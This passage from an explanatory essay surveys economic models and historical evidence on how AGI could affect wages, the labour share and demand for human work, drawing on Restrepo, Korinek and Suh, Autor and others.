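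Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount while the economy grows, without its price rising too far. He suggests it may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

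In the model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If only people ran the power stations while AI did everything else, the supply of electricity would level off, because the number of people is fixed, while demand kept growing. The price of electricity would rise until it became worthwhile to run power stations with compute, however much compute that took. People could still work there, but alongside AI. Comparative advantage, the principle that trading partners gain by specialising, would not keep any bottleneck work exclusively human, because people could not supply enough of it. Supplementary work can stay exclusively human because growth does not depend on having more of it.

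AI's ability to expand all bottleneck work changes how people and compute combine. Before AGI, each makes the other more valuable, since a data centre is of little use without people to do the work that computers can't. Afterwards, one can simply replace the other. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping takes AI five units of compute. A bookkeeper who works for an hour frees those five units for something else, so employing her has the same effect on output as adding five units of compute. If AI can do every kind of work, all human work has an exchange rate like this, and the economy's resources add up to a single total:

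output = A × (machine compute + compute needed to replicate human work)

A is the output that one unit of compute produces. Any supplementary work that AI leaves to people adds a limited amount to output. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. A therefore does not fall as compute becomes abundant, and in the long run output grows as fast as compute.

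### Pay at the price of compute

If a unit of compute produces £4 of output, and AI needs five units to do an hour of the bookkeeper's work, her marginal product is £20 an hour. In a competitive market that is also her wage, because a firm that had to pay her more would buy the five units of compute instead. People who can do several kinds of work earn most by doing the one that would take AI the most compute.

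People who do the supplementary work that AI leaves to them earn less than it would cost to replace them. A potter, for example, may earn less than the cost of the compute that could do her work, because so many people already make pots. If potters' pay rose to the cost of that compute, firms would start to automate pottery.

A worker's pay depends on how hard her work is for AI compared with other work. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and a bookkeeper's pay would stay at £20. If they halved it only for bookkeeping, her pay would drop to little more than £10, unless she could switch to other work.

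The total amount of compute does not affect a worker's wage, but it does affect the labour share. The table shows what happens when AI can do all work and all of it is worth automating, assuming that all human work together is worth one unit of compute and that each unit of compute produces one unit of output.

| Machine compute | Human work, in units of compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
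|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Output is 50 times higher in the last row than in the first, but workers can buy exactly the same amount. The whole increase goes to whoever owns the compute.

The collapse of the labour share could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. Even at the lower figure, eight billion human brains have about 80,000 times as much compute as all the world's computers. Machine compute would have to double about 16 times to reach the first row of the table. These numbers are very rough, because AI might need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same work. But Restrepo cites another estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would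 make the human contribution negligible.

Wages stay flat in the table because technology does not improve. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, so that more compute leads to better technology. His equation for output implies that wages then rise at the same rate as technology, while output rises faster. For example, if compute grew by 20 per cent a year and technology by 10 per cent, wages would grow by about 10 per cent a year and output by about 30 per cent, so the labour share would still fall towards zero.

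### Would workers be worse off than before?

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group never earn less than they did before AGI. Suppose each worker produced £100 a day in an economy without computers. After AGI arrives, some of them could set up a zone without AI and still produce £100 each by working as before. If they earned only £80 a day outside the zone, moving into it would increase the economy's output by £20 per worker. In a competitive economy, no such gain would remain, so average pay outside the zone must be at least £100. The argument concerns only total wages, so people in particular occupations could still earn less than before.

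The zone works only if people and compute are the only scarce inputs. A farming community without AI would need land, and if AI companies wanted the same fields for data centres or solar panels, the workers might not be able to afford the rent. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails, but replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and rents would still rise. But if wages fell from £70 to £40 while rents rose from £30 to £80, the total would rise from £100 to £120, and a worker who owned no land would lose almost half her income.

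Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper that he compares full automation with no automation at all. Workers today already earn more than they would with no automation, and they could lose that gain if machines did all the work.

The argument about the zone can be adapted to an economy that already has computers, but the people in the zone would then need their share of today's computers as well. The argument would therefore show only that wages plus the income from today's computers could not fall. If better algorithms made those computers more valuable, their owners could gain while workers lost.

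### Gradual and sudden wage cuts

How wages change on the way to full automation depends on whether compute or algorithms hold AI back. Suppose a translator earns £40 an hour, and AI could do her remaining tasks but would need £60 of compute for each hour of her work. Firms will wait until that compute costs £40 before they use AI. The translator's pay will not suddenly change when they do, but from then on it will follow the price of compute.

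The translator may already have been through several smaller adjustments. When compute is the limit, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Her pay falls for a while as she and her colleagues gradually move from simple documents to harder ones, then recovers because growing output makes the remaining human work more valuable. Workers' total pay rises throughout.

The change is abrupt if compute is plentiful but no algorithm can do the translator's last task. Her £40 then includes a premium because nobody can get the work done any other way. If someone discovers an algorithm that does the task with £10 of compute, her pay drops to £10 as soon as firms adopt it. At the same time, pay may rise for other workers whose tasks AI still can't do. Workers' total pay can jump up or down, depending on how much the discovery adds to output.

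The actual path could combine the two, as Restrepo notes. For many office tasks, the low running costs described earlier suggest that AI's ability currently limits automation more than its cost does, which would make sudden wage cuts more likely. But firms would not adopt a new system overnight, because they would first have to integrate it and check its work.

### How wages can collapse before AI can do everything

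Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can rise and then collapse before AI can do every task. In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. All machines count as capital, including robots, factories and computers. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

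In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital per unit of labour, and the tasks are strong complements. Their equations give the following results, with output and the wage both set to 1 when people do everything.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 75% | 5.6 | 5.5 | 98% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
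| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation helps workers, because plentiful machines handle the automated tasks easily and people can concentrate on the few that hold back output. But as the number of human tasks shrinks, more people crowd into each one. Once machines can do about 91 per cent of tasks, there are as many people in each human task as machines in each automated one. An extra person is then worth no more than an extra machine, even though 9 per cent of tasks still need people. By then, the wage has fallen by about 85 per cent from its peak.

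Restrepo's result is less reassuring than it seems. The table shows that the wage after full automation is no lower than the wage with no automation, as he says, but it is far below the peak. Korinek and Suh's main simulations start from an economy more like today's, in which machines already do 61 per cent of tasks and workers receive 66 per cent of income. With the same technology, their equations put the wage after full automation about 64 per cent below this starting level. Technology would have to become almost three times as productive to return the wage to that level. Automated research could make that possible, and Korinek and Suh find that it would raise both wages and the return on capital.

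### The race between automation and capital

The economy in the table has a fixed amount of capital. In reality, automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, which raises the value of the remaining human tasks again. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and the growth of capital.

If some tasks always remain for people, the speed of automation could determine whether it helps or harms workers. In the simulations, long-run wage growth is fastest, at 18 per cent a year, when machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. If they take over 15 per cent a year, wages grow by only 6 per cent. If they take over more than 18 per cent, automation proceeds faster than capital accumulates, and wages collapse and then stay flat. The exact numbers depend on assumptions about saving and productivity.

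Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | They grow along with output, at about 2% a year |
| AI can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AI can do everything within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| AI quickly takes over many tasks, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

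In the scenario where full automation takes 20 years, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is inspired by this scenario. The chart therefore depends on the assumption that human work has a maximum complexity, which machines will reach. If there is no maximum, people may always have well-paid work, as in the scenario with slow automation.

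New kinds of work do not keep wages from falling in this model, although they have done so in the past. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job is a new combination of very small tasks that people could already do. Writing instructions for AI, for example, involves deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can do all these tasks, they can also do the new job. This reasoning is plausible if AI can do everything, but it leaves out the time firms would need to reorganise work around AI.

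### Can a falling labour share be good for wages?

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so it can rise while the share falls if output grows enough, as in the task model described earlier. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Automation that lowers the labour share raises wages while the share is above that level, but lowers them once the share is below it.

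Korinek and Suh's example has the same pattern. The wage rises almost sevenfold as the labour share falls from 100 to 84 per cent, then loses the whole gain as the share falls to 9 per cent. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Autor and Kausik ask which side of the wage peak today's economies are on, while Korinek and Suh follow automation until it is complete.

Autor and Kausik estimate that more automation would still raise wages in the United States and 11 other rich countries. For the United States, they find that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share, such as from 60 to 59.4 per cent of income, raises wages by about 2.4 per cent. By their estimate, the falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries, the share rose slightly after 1995, which they think held wages back.

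The theorem is more convincing than these estimates, which depend on the logarithm of capital per hour worked and so change with the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of the formula, with a labour share of 60 per cent and $200 of capital per hour, a 1 per cent fall in the share raises wages by about 2.2 per cent if capital is measured in dollars, but lowers them by about 2 per cent if it is measured in thousands of dollars.

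The data also come from economies in which machines did only part of the work, so they cannot show where the peak will be once AI can do much more. If the labour share falls because firms gain market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too, since workers would not become more productive.

The same problem affects other forecasts based on past experience. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds that AI raises wages unless firms can substitute it for labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates describe machines that needed people to work with them. Restrepo instead assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, in which case only cost limits how far firms can substitute it for labour.

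### When land and energy are scarce

Scarce inputs are the greatest threat to wages in these models. In Restrepo's model, wages stay level only because each additional unit of compute produces as much as the last. If compute needs land, minerals or energy whose supply cannot grow with it, each additional unit eventually produces less, and wages that depend on the value of compute fall too.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital, land and technology. In this formula, AI that can do all work has the same effect as a huge increase in the number of workers. Suppose labour receives 60 per cent of income, capital 30 per cent and land 10 per cent, and AI makes the workforce a hundred times larger. If capital and land stay the same, wages fall by 84 per cent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, so that only land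 is scarce, wages fall by 37 per cent. Productivity would have to rise by 58 per cent to offset that smaller fall.

Epoch AI's author thinks that AI could improve technology fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. Once technology stopped improving, more AI workers would keep pushing wages down.

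In the past, hunger limited how far wages could fall, because when people could not afford food, the population shrank and labour became scarcer. AI does not need food, so it could keep working at wages on which people would starve. The author estimates about a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125. These are personal guesses, not results of the model. They concern only wages, so people with income from property or the state could still live well.

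Even a small need for scarce inputs can stop wages from rising. Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as minerals, that receives 10 per cent of income. In their slow-automation scenario, wages keep rising without this input but peak after about ten years with it. Because the input is fixed, the returns to further investment diminish, and capital accumulates too slowly to keep up with automation. After 25 years, labour is no scarcer than capital, even though some tasks still need people.

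Some economists who expect people to keep well-paid jobs still worry that AI could take so much land and energy that too little remains for people. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* considers this the main economic danger and therefore favours some limit on data centres.

### How far do the objections to Restrepo reach?

Thompson and colleagues also raise the problem of scarce inputs, such as rare earth minerals. They argue that Restrepo's results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. This is their most serious objection, because it affects both of his main claims, that the economy can grow simply by adding compute and that workers as a group won't become poorer.

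They also doubt that constant returns apply to what people want. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like healthcare and entertainment, and they may eventually have enough of some goods. If more compute mostly produced things people barely wanted, its value would fall, and so would the pay of anyone competing with it. This would harm workers less than a shortage of land would, because the goods they buy could become cheaper at the same time.

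Another objection is that compute cannot replace some human work at all. Spectators watch athletes because they are human, for instance, so a faster robot would not be a substitute. But Thompson and colleagues concede that this need not stop growth. The economy can keep growing without more athletes if AI does enough other kinds of work. Athletes might earn much more than Restrepo's limit on pay allows, because no amount of compute could replace them.

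Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would receive what they add to output. If the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, they might be able to change the economy's rules for distributing income. Restrepo's wage calculation would then not apply, even if he were right about production.

Finally, Restrepo takes the growth of compute for granted. Thompson and colleagues note that annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Chips designed for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can partly make up for slower progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45. But algorithms have limits too, and without further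 gains in efficiency, more compute would cost proportionally more.

Slower growth in compute would delay Restrepo's result but not overturn it. If compute stopped growing, however, workers' share of income would stop falling. In the example where all human work is worth one unit, workers would permanently keep 10 per cent of income if machine compute stopped growing at nine units. Firms might also never find it worthwhile to automate some bottleneck work, and the people doing it would keep the higher pay that comes from being hard to replace.

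## What could keep human labour in demand?

Employers will need people as long as there is work that people do better or more cheaply than machines, or that customers want a person to do. So far there has always been plenty of such work. Most reasons to expect this to continue depend on things machines cannot yet do, so they weaken as AI improves. The main exception is that customers value some work because a person does it.

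### New jobs after old machines

Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 US census and as inventor of aeroplanes in the 1910 census. The Census Bureau sorts such answers using an index of tens of thousands of job titles, and adds a title when it appears often enough and differs enough from existing ones. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "fingernail technician" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

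Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of the index and estimated that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers. These figures are approximate. The bureau does not count how many people hold each title, so the method assumes that if half of an occupation's titles are new, half of its workers hold them. Many new titles also describe a speciality within older work. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but some restaurant staff had been choosing wine for customers long before.

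Labour-saving machines did not automatically create new work. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of jobs. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled workers' tasks (for example, a 1976 patent for processing mail automatically) and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced (for example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails). New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents, while automation patents reduced employment and created no new titles. The results held when the researchers looked only at inventions that grew out of breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it more likely that the inventions caused the changes.

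In the past, people found new work because other inventions and growing demand created it. That history is less reassuring now because the balance between automation and the forces that create work seems to have worsened. Since about 1980, automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, while technology that augments workers has not become any better at raising it, although Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to settle this. Before 1980, many of the new jobs were in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, graduates have found new work mostly in the professions, where AI can now do some of it, and people without degrees have found it mainly in low-paid personal and health services.

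### What became of the people whom machines displaced

New jobs may also go to different people from those who lost the old ones. Around 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and most worked for AT&T, the country's largest employer. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the US telephone network, one city at a time, so callers could dial numbers themselves.

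*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) found that after the change in each city, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. These jobs made up only about 2 per cent of young women's employment, but turnover was so high that they might have given 10 to 15 per cent of young women a start in work. Even so, the share of young women with a job did not fall, and more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers.

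Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be doing the same job than they would have been otherwise. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those who still worked, roughly a tenth ended up in a lower-paid occupation because of the change.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the recovery came about because other employers found new uses for the young women who would have become operators. Advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20 per cent after a city adopted mechanical switching. Higher productivity did not cause the recovery, since mechanical switching saved about 2.4 seconds per call and telephone companies usually raised their rates when they introduced it. But young women's employment did fall in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

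When mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, young women could still find work typing or waiting tables because the switches could not do those jobs, but an AI system that answers telephones can also type letters. The losses may also fall on different workers. In the 1920s and 1930s, newcomers adapted and experienced operators suffered, whereas the US payroll data described earlier show experienced workers keeping their jobs while employers hire fewer beginners.

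Industrial robots displaced people without creating enough new work nearby, at least for some years. According to MIT Sloan, the number of robots in the United States grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, to one per thousand workers. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets with different exposure to them. MIT News reports that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with a job by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent, and that each robot replaced about 3.3 workers. The increase between 1993 and 2007, three-quarters of a robot per thousand workers, would therefore have lowered the national employment share by about 0.15 points, a small loss for the country that fell heavily on some areas.

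### How long can workers wait?

Technology that eventually makes workers richer can take longer than a working life to do so. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and wages by 123 per cent. Allen argues that wages lagged at first because the new technology increased the demand for capital, which doubled the rate of profit. Owners invested much of their profit, and wages began to keep pace with output once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology.

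In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes that owners gained at workers' expense. He finds that output per worker grew by 39 per cent when Allen's method is applied correctly, and that wages grew by 18 per cent on Allen's own price index, which narrows the gap from 34 points to 21. He also distinguishes what wages could buy from what they cost employers. Manufactured goods such as cotton cloth became cheaper relative to the things workers bought. Measured against the price of what the economy produced, wages grew about as fast as output per worker in the long run. He estimates that labour's share of income was 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860.

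Workers' living standards rose slowly in both accounts. If Crafts is right, this was mainly because productivity grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year before 1830, while the population was growing fast. Britain would then be a poor guide to what happens when a technology replaces labour quickly. Allen's account fits that case better, but the later rise in wages he describes required the new capital to employ people. Investment in AI that runs without workers would not have the same effect.

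### Could people go the way of horses?

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that workers might lose their place in production as horses had. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after the spread of cars, lorries and tractors. The economy grew enormously over those decades without creating new work for horses.

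The decline of working horses was hard to predict from their numbers, which had grown throughout the railway age. Trains carried more goods, and horses were needed to move those goods to and from the station. Steam engines complemented horses, but petrol engines later replaced horses on roads and farms. An owner had a reason to keep a working horse only while its work was worth more than its feed and stabling. Once a tractor could pull the same load for less, horses became unprofitable, even though they could pull as much as ever.

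People can learn a wider range of work than horses can. When machines made muscle power cheap, horses had little else to offer, but millions of people could learn other work, such as bookkeeping. This is why machines that replaced human strength did not end human employment. But the ability to learn new work protects people only while some useful work remains that machines cannot learn to do more cheaply. If AI can do all economically valuable work, a person looking for a new occupation will be closer to the horse's position than to that of a farmhand who took an office job in 1920.

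The comparison is much weaker as a prediction of what would happen to people without work. Horses owned no land, had no savings and could not vote, and their owners could breed fewer of them. The history of horses does show that an economy can grow for decades while demand for one kind of worker collapses. It also shows that usefulness for work isn't the only source of demand, since Americans still keep horses for riding, sport and company.

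### Trading with a more productive partner

Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. Economists call this principle comparative advantage and usually trace it to Ricardo. In the following invented example, a machine is better than a person at both writing reports and cooking meals.

| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
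| Machine | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Working alone for eight hours, the person could write four reports and cook eight meals. Suppose she can trade one meal for one report. If she cooks all day, she makes 16 meals, keeps eight and trades the rest for eight reports, twice as many as she had when working alone. The machine's owner gets eight meals for eight reports. Cooking those meals would have taken the machine 24 minutes, enough time to write 24 reports. Both sides gain because the person gives up less writing to cook a meal than the machine would.

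Whether AI will always leave work for people, as some economists conclude, depends on how much AI there is. A thousand people cooking for eight hours a day might make 16,000 meals, and ten machines running around the clock might write 14,400 reports. It could then be reasonable for people to do the cooking and machines the writing. But a thousand machines could write 1.44 million reports, or 90 for each meal. Long before there were that many machines, meals would be so scarce relative to reports that owners would switch some machines to cooking.

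That is why comparative advantage does not guarantee people any bottleneck work in Restrepo's model. He adds that in Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but the other need not. When one side is much larger, it produces both goods, and its own costs set the price at which they trade. In the example of meals and reports, a meal would then trade for three reports, since at any higher price more machines would switch to cooking.

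This price is good for the cook. She earns two meals an hour, worth six reports, compared with two reports when meals and reports traded one for one. But the price can change even if her work stays the same. If better robots let machines cook 60 meals an hour, a meal would be worth only one report, and her hourly pay would fall back to two reports.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. Suppose the cook needs a kitchen, machines are back to making 20 meals an hour, and kitchens are so scarce that a meal now sells for four reports. A machine produces 80 reports' worth of meals an hour in a kitchen and could write 60 reports elsewhere, so its owner would pay up to 20 reports an hour in rent. The cook makes two meals an hour, worth only eight reports, so she cannot match that rent. If she has to write reports instead, she earns one an hour, and her pay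 for an eight-hour day buys two meals, compared with the 16 she used to cook in that time.

She still has a job in this example, and she is still better off trading than not trading. What has gone is her access to the things she needs to be productive, as with the scarce land described earlier. Seth Benzell raises the same objection to Restrepo's model in a podcast with Andrey Fradkin, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*

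### The steps that AI cannot do

Automating most of a job can make the rest more valuable. One version of this argument takes its name from the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a theory that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, a product is worth little unless every step in making it goes right. The chances of success therefore multiply:

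expected value = value if everything works × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the chance that one step succeeds. Suppose a project is worth $1,000 and has five steps, and a person gets each of them right 90 per cent of the time. Its expected value is about $590. If AI takes over four of the steps and gets each right 99 per cent of the time, the expected value rises to about $865. Care in the remaining step also matters more, because raising its success rate by one percentage point now adds $9.60 instead of $6.60. The person also has more time for that step, and if she uses it to reach 98 per cent, the expected value rises to about $941.

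A related argument is that people will still be needed for weak links, the steps that hold back a whole process. If a project takes a person ten hours and AI can do nine hours of the work instantly, the last hour still needs a person. However fast the AI becomes, each person can complete at most ten times as many projects as before. That makes an hour of human work far more productive, but it does not necessarily keep everyone employed. If customers want only twice as many projects, the firm needs a fifth of its original staff.

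These steps differ from what Restrepo calls bottleneck work, which is work that the economy needs more and more of as it grows, whoever does it. Fradkin says that other economists at the conference where Restrepo presented his paper used "bottleneck" for something small that AI still needs a person to do, such as providing a bank account number. A human step that is a weak link now can later be automated.

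Once AI can do the last step, the person loses most of her bargaining power, even if she is still better at it. In the example, the firm at first has nothing to sell without her, so her step is worth up to $941. When AI can do the step with a 95 per cent success rate, the firm can get an expected $913 without her, so it would pay her at most about $29 more than the AI costs. Restrepo's model predicts this drop in pay when a worker's last task becomes automatable, and Korinek and Suh find a similar collapse in pay across the whole economy.

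Hand-loom weavers in Britain went through both stages. The supply of yarn increased in the 1780s, and weaving it into cloth still took people. *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (Allen, 2018) describes the 1790s as a golden age in which hand-loom weaving expanded and earnings rose. But high earnings made it more profitable to replace the weavers. Even a fairly inefficient power loom, which was cheaper to develop, could now pay for itself.

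The power loom then devalued the weavers' skills. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write that within a few decades, a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned lower wages and worked in dangerous conditions, displaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers. Similarly, if a worker's pay rises because AI has automated everything around her, her job is not necessarily safe. The more she earns, the more a firm can save by automating her step too.

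### Work that people want from people

Some customers pay for who does the work as well as for the result. Benzell's example is the pidyon haben, a Jewish ceremony in which a payment of five silver coins redeems a firstborn son from service to the Temple. The payment has to go to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. Benzell thinks that AI, by definition, cannot take over this role. Fradkin can imagine a virtual kohen, but Benzell answers that a human rabbi would decide whether it counted.

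Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human for most services. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from far better medical care because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is convincing for medicine, because parents want the child to recover, but much less so for worship or sport, where the human participant is part of what people value.

Customers' preference for people could keep some human labour in demand. A rough test is whether they would feel cheated on learning afterwards that a machine had done the work. A football fan would, and so would someone who had been exchanging letters with what she believed was a friend, but a patient whose infection had cleared up probably would not. Many jobs contain both kinds of work. An elderly man might be glad to have a machine lift him out of the bath but not regard an hour's conversation with it as company, so a preference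 for people could keep his carer employed for the conversation but not for the lifting.

How much paid work human services would support depends on whether people want more of them as they get richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then raises output to 10,000. If people spend 5 per cent of their income on human services and all of it goes to the workers who provide them, total wages are 500. The labour share falls from 60 to 5 per cent, but workers together earn more than eight times as much as before. If people instead want only a fixed amount of human services, worth 10 units, total wages fall to a sixth of what they were.

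Fradkin leans towards the view that demand has a limit, at least for music, since the world needs only so many live performances. But prices could rise even if the number of performances did not. Rich customers might bid against each other for the few musicians or carers they wanted, because no machine could add to the supply. They would have less reason to bid if millions of people were looking for such work.

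The number of jobs also depends on which human services people want. One athlete can entertain millions of viewers, so even huge demand for human sport might support few athletes. Care given to one person at a time could employ many more people than sport or recorded music, if those who need it can pay. If most people had lost their wages, the customers would mainly be owners of AI and people with public support.

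Restrepo expects hospitality and live performance to stay largely human because AI would be used for more important work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*). The limit on pay in his model would still apply to these workers, unless customers refused a machine however cheap it was.

Benzell thinks there is a more than 90 per cent chance that labour's share of income will fall very far within a hundred years of AGI, perhaps to between 5 and 20 per cent, but a less than 10 per cent chance that it will fall below 1 per cent. He puts the chance that average real wages will be higher than today at about 70 per cent, and Fradkin puts it at about 80 per cent. These are informal guesses, and they rest partly on the assumption that people will still want other people to provide some things.

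### Will physical work last longer?

AI needs a robot to do physical work such as mending a pipe. Progress on the office tests described earlier is not enough to establish Restrepo's assumption that AI will eventually do physical work too. The industrial robots that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied do jobs such as welding, painting and packaging in factories, which can arrange their floors to suit the robots, whereas a plumber has to work in whatever kitchen the customer has.

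For now, AI's growth is increasing demand for some manual trades. Lichtenberg cites figures from the hiring platform Skillit that put average pay for construction workers on US data centre projects at about $81,800 a year, about 32 per cent more than on other projects. Electrical work makes up an estimated 45 to 70 per cent of the cost of building a data centre, and some electricians earn $260,000 a year.

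Lichtenberg compares this to the temporary premium in Restrepo's model for workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do. The premium could disappear even if robots made no progress. It depends partly on a boom in data centre construction, which may end once owners have built enough. High pay also attracts new workers. If office workers displaced by AI retrain as electricians, they will compete with existing electricians, so physical work could keep people employed but at lower pay.

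Robots would also spread more slowly than software, because somebody has to build each one. If factories made a million robots a year and each did the work of two people, replacing 20 million workers would take ten years, even if no robot wore out. Cost might not hold robots back for long, though. A robot that cost $100,000 and worked 5,000 hours a year for five years would cost $4 an hour. Even if energy, repairs and supervision added another $10, the total of $14 an hour would be less than most plumbers cost. Plumbers keep their jobs mainly because robots cannot yet do the work reliably, and better AI could change that.

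The trades are also too small to employ everyone who is displaced. Lichtenberg reports that the United States will need about 300,000 more electricians over the next decade, plus 200,000 to replace those due to retire. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 15 million people over ten years, so even if displaced workers filled all of these jobs, only one in 30 would get one.

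## Who would count as useful or useless?

Writers who expect human work to run out often call the people left without it useless. The word is incomplete, because a person is useful or useless only to someone and for some purpose. If AI did a bookkeeper's work for less than she could live on, she would be useless to employers, but her son would need her as much as before.

### Harari's useless class

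In *The rise of the useless class*, Yuval Noah Harari (2017) warns that AI might create a huge class of people "devoid of any economic, political or even artistic value". They would be useless in the sense that they contributed nothing to the "prosperity, power and glory of society", and they would be unemployable as well as unemployed. Harari asks what "we" should do with all the superfluous people, but his argument implies that most of his readers would be among them.

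Harari reasons that animals, including people, are collections of algorithms shaped by natural selection, and that a calculation gives the same result in a brain as in a chip. Machines could therefore in principle learn to do anything people do. His argument does not address cost, though he cites a 2013 forecast that gave archaeologists only a 0.7 per cent chance of losing their jobs to algorithms by 2033, partly because nobody would make much money by automating archaeology.

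A machine can take a person's job without matching all her abilities. Harari points out that a hunter-gatherer had to make spear points, find edible mushrooms and bandage wounds, while a cardiologist or taxi driver uses a much narrower set of skills. He says that most modern jobs leave 99 per cent of human abilities unused. The number is rhetorical, but it undermines his own label, "useless", because if a cardiologist's job used so few of her abilities, losing it is very weak evidence about the others.

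Harari was more cautious a year later. *A New Useless Class?* (Collins, 2018) quotes him as writing that we know of no third kind of skill, besides manual and cognitive, in which people will always have an edge. But he expected new creative jobs to keep appearing for at least a few more decades.

Karl Marx, by contrast, thought that capitalism kept creating a surplus population of workers without steady jobs, and that employers benefited from it. Workers with jobs could not ask for much when others were waiting to replace them, and employers had people to hire when business picked up. The unemployed were useful to employers because they could do the work. If machines could do it for less than a person can live on, the unemployed would no longer be useful in these ways.

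Hannah Arendt argued that totalitarian governments made people superfluous in a political sense, beginning by taking away their legal rights. This can happen even if no machine outperforms people, and a country with little use for its citizens' labour could still protect their rights.

### The permanent underclass

In 2025 and 2026, people in the AI industry began to talk about a "permanent underclass". The journalist Jasmine Sun explains the idea in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), an essay first published in the New York Times. The theory is that people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labour. After that, everyone stays in their current class, with the rich directing the machines and the rest living on welfare. One 23-year-old founder told Sun that this year might be people's last chance "to be a part of the innovation".

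In this theory, people's security depends more on what they own than on their ability. An engineer with $5 million in shares would be safe even if AI wrote better code than he did, but a more skilled engineer with student debt and no assets would not be.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, divides people by ability instead. In an essay from January 2026, he warned of an unemployed or very low-paid "underclass" of people with "lower intellectual ability", which would grow as AI improved. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* takes him to mean that people would lose out because of their general cognitive ability, not their choice of occupation. If so, retraining would not help them much.

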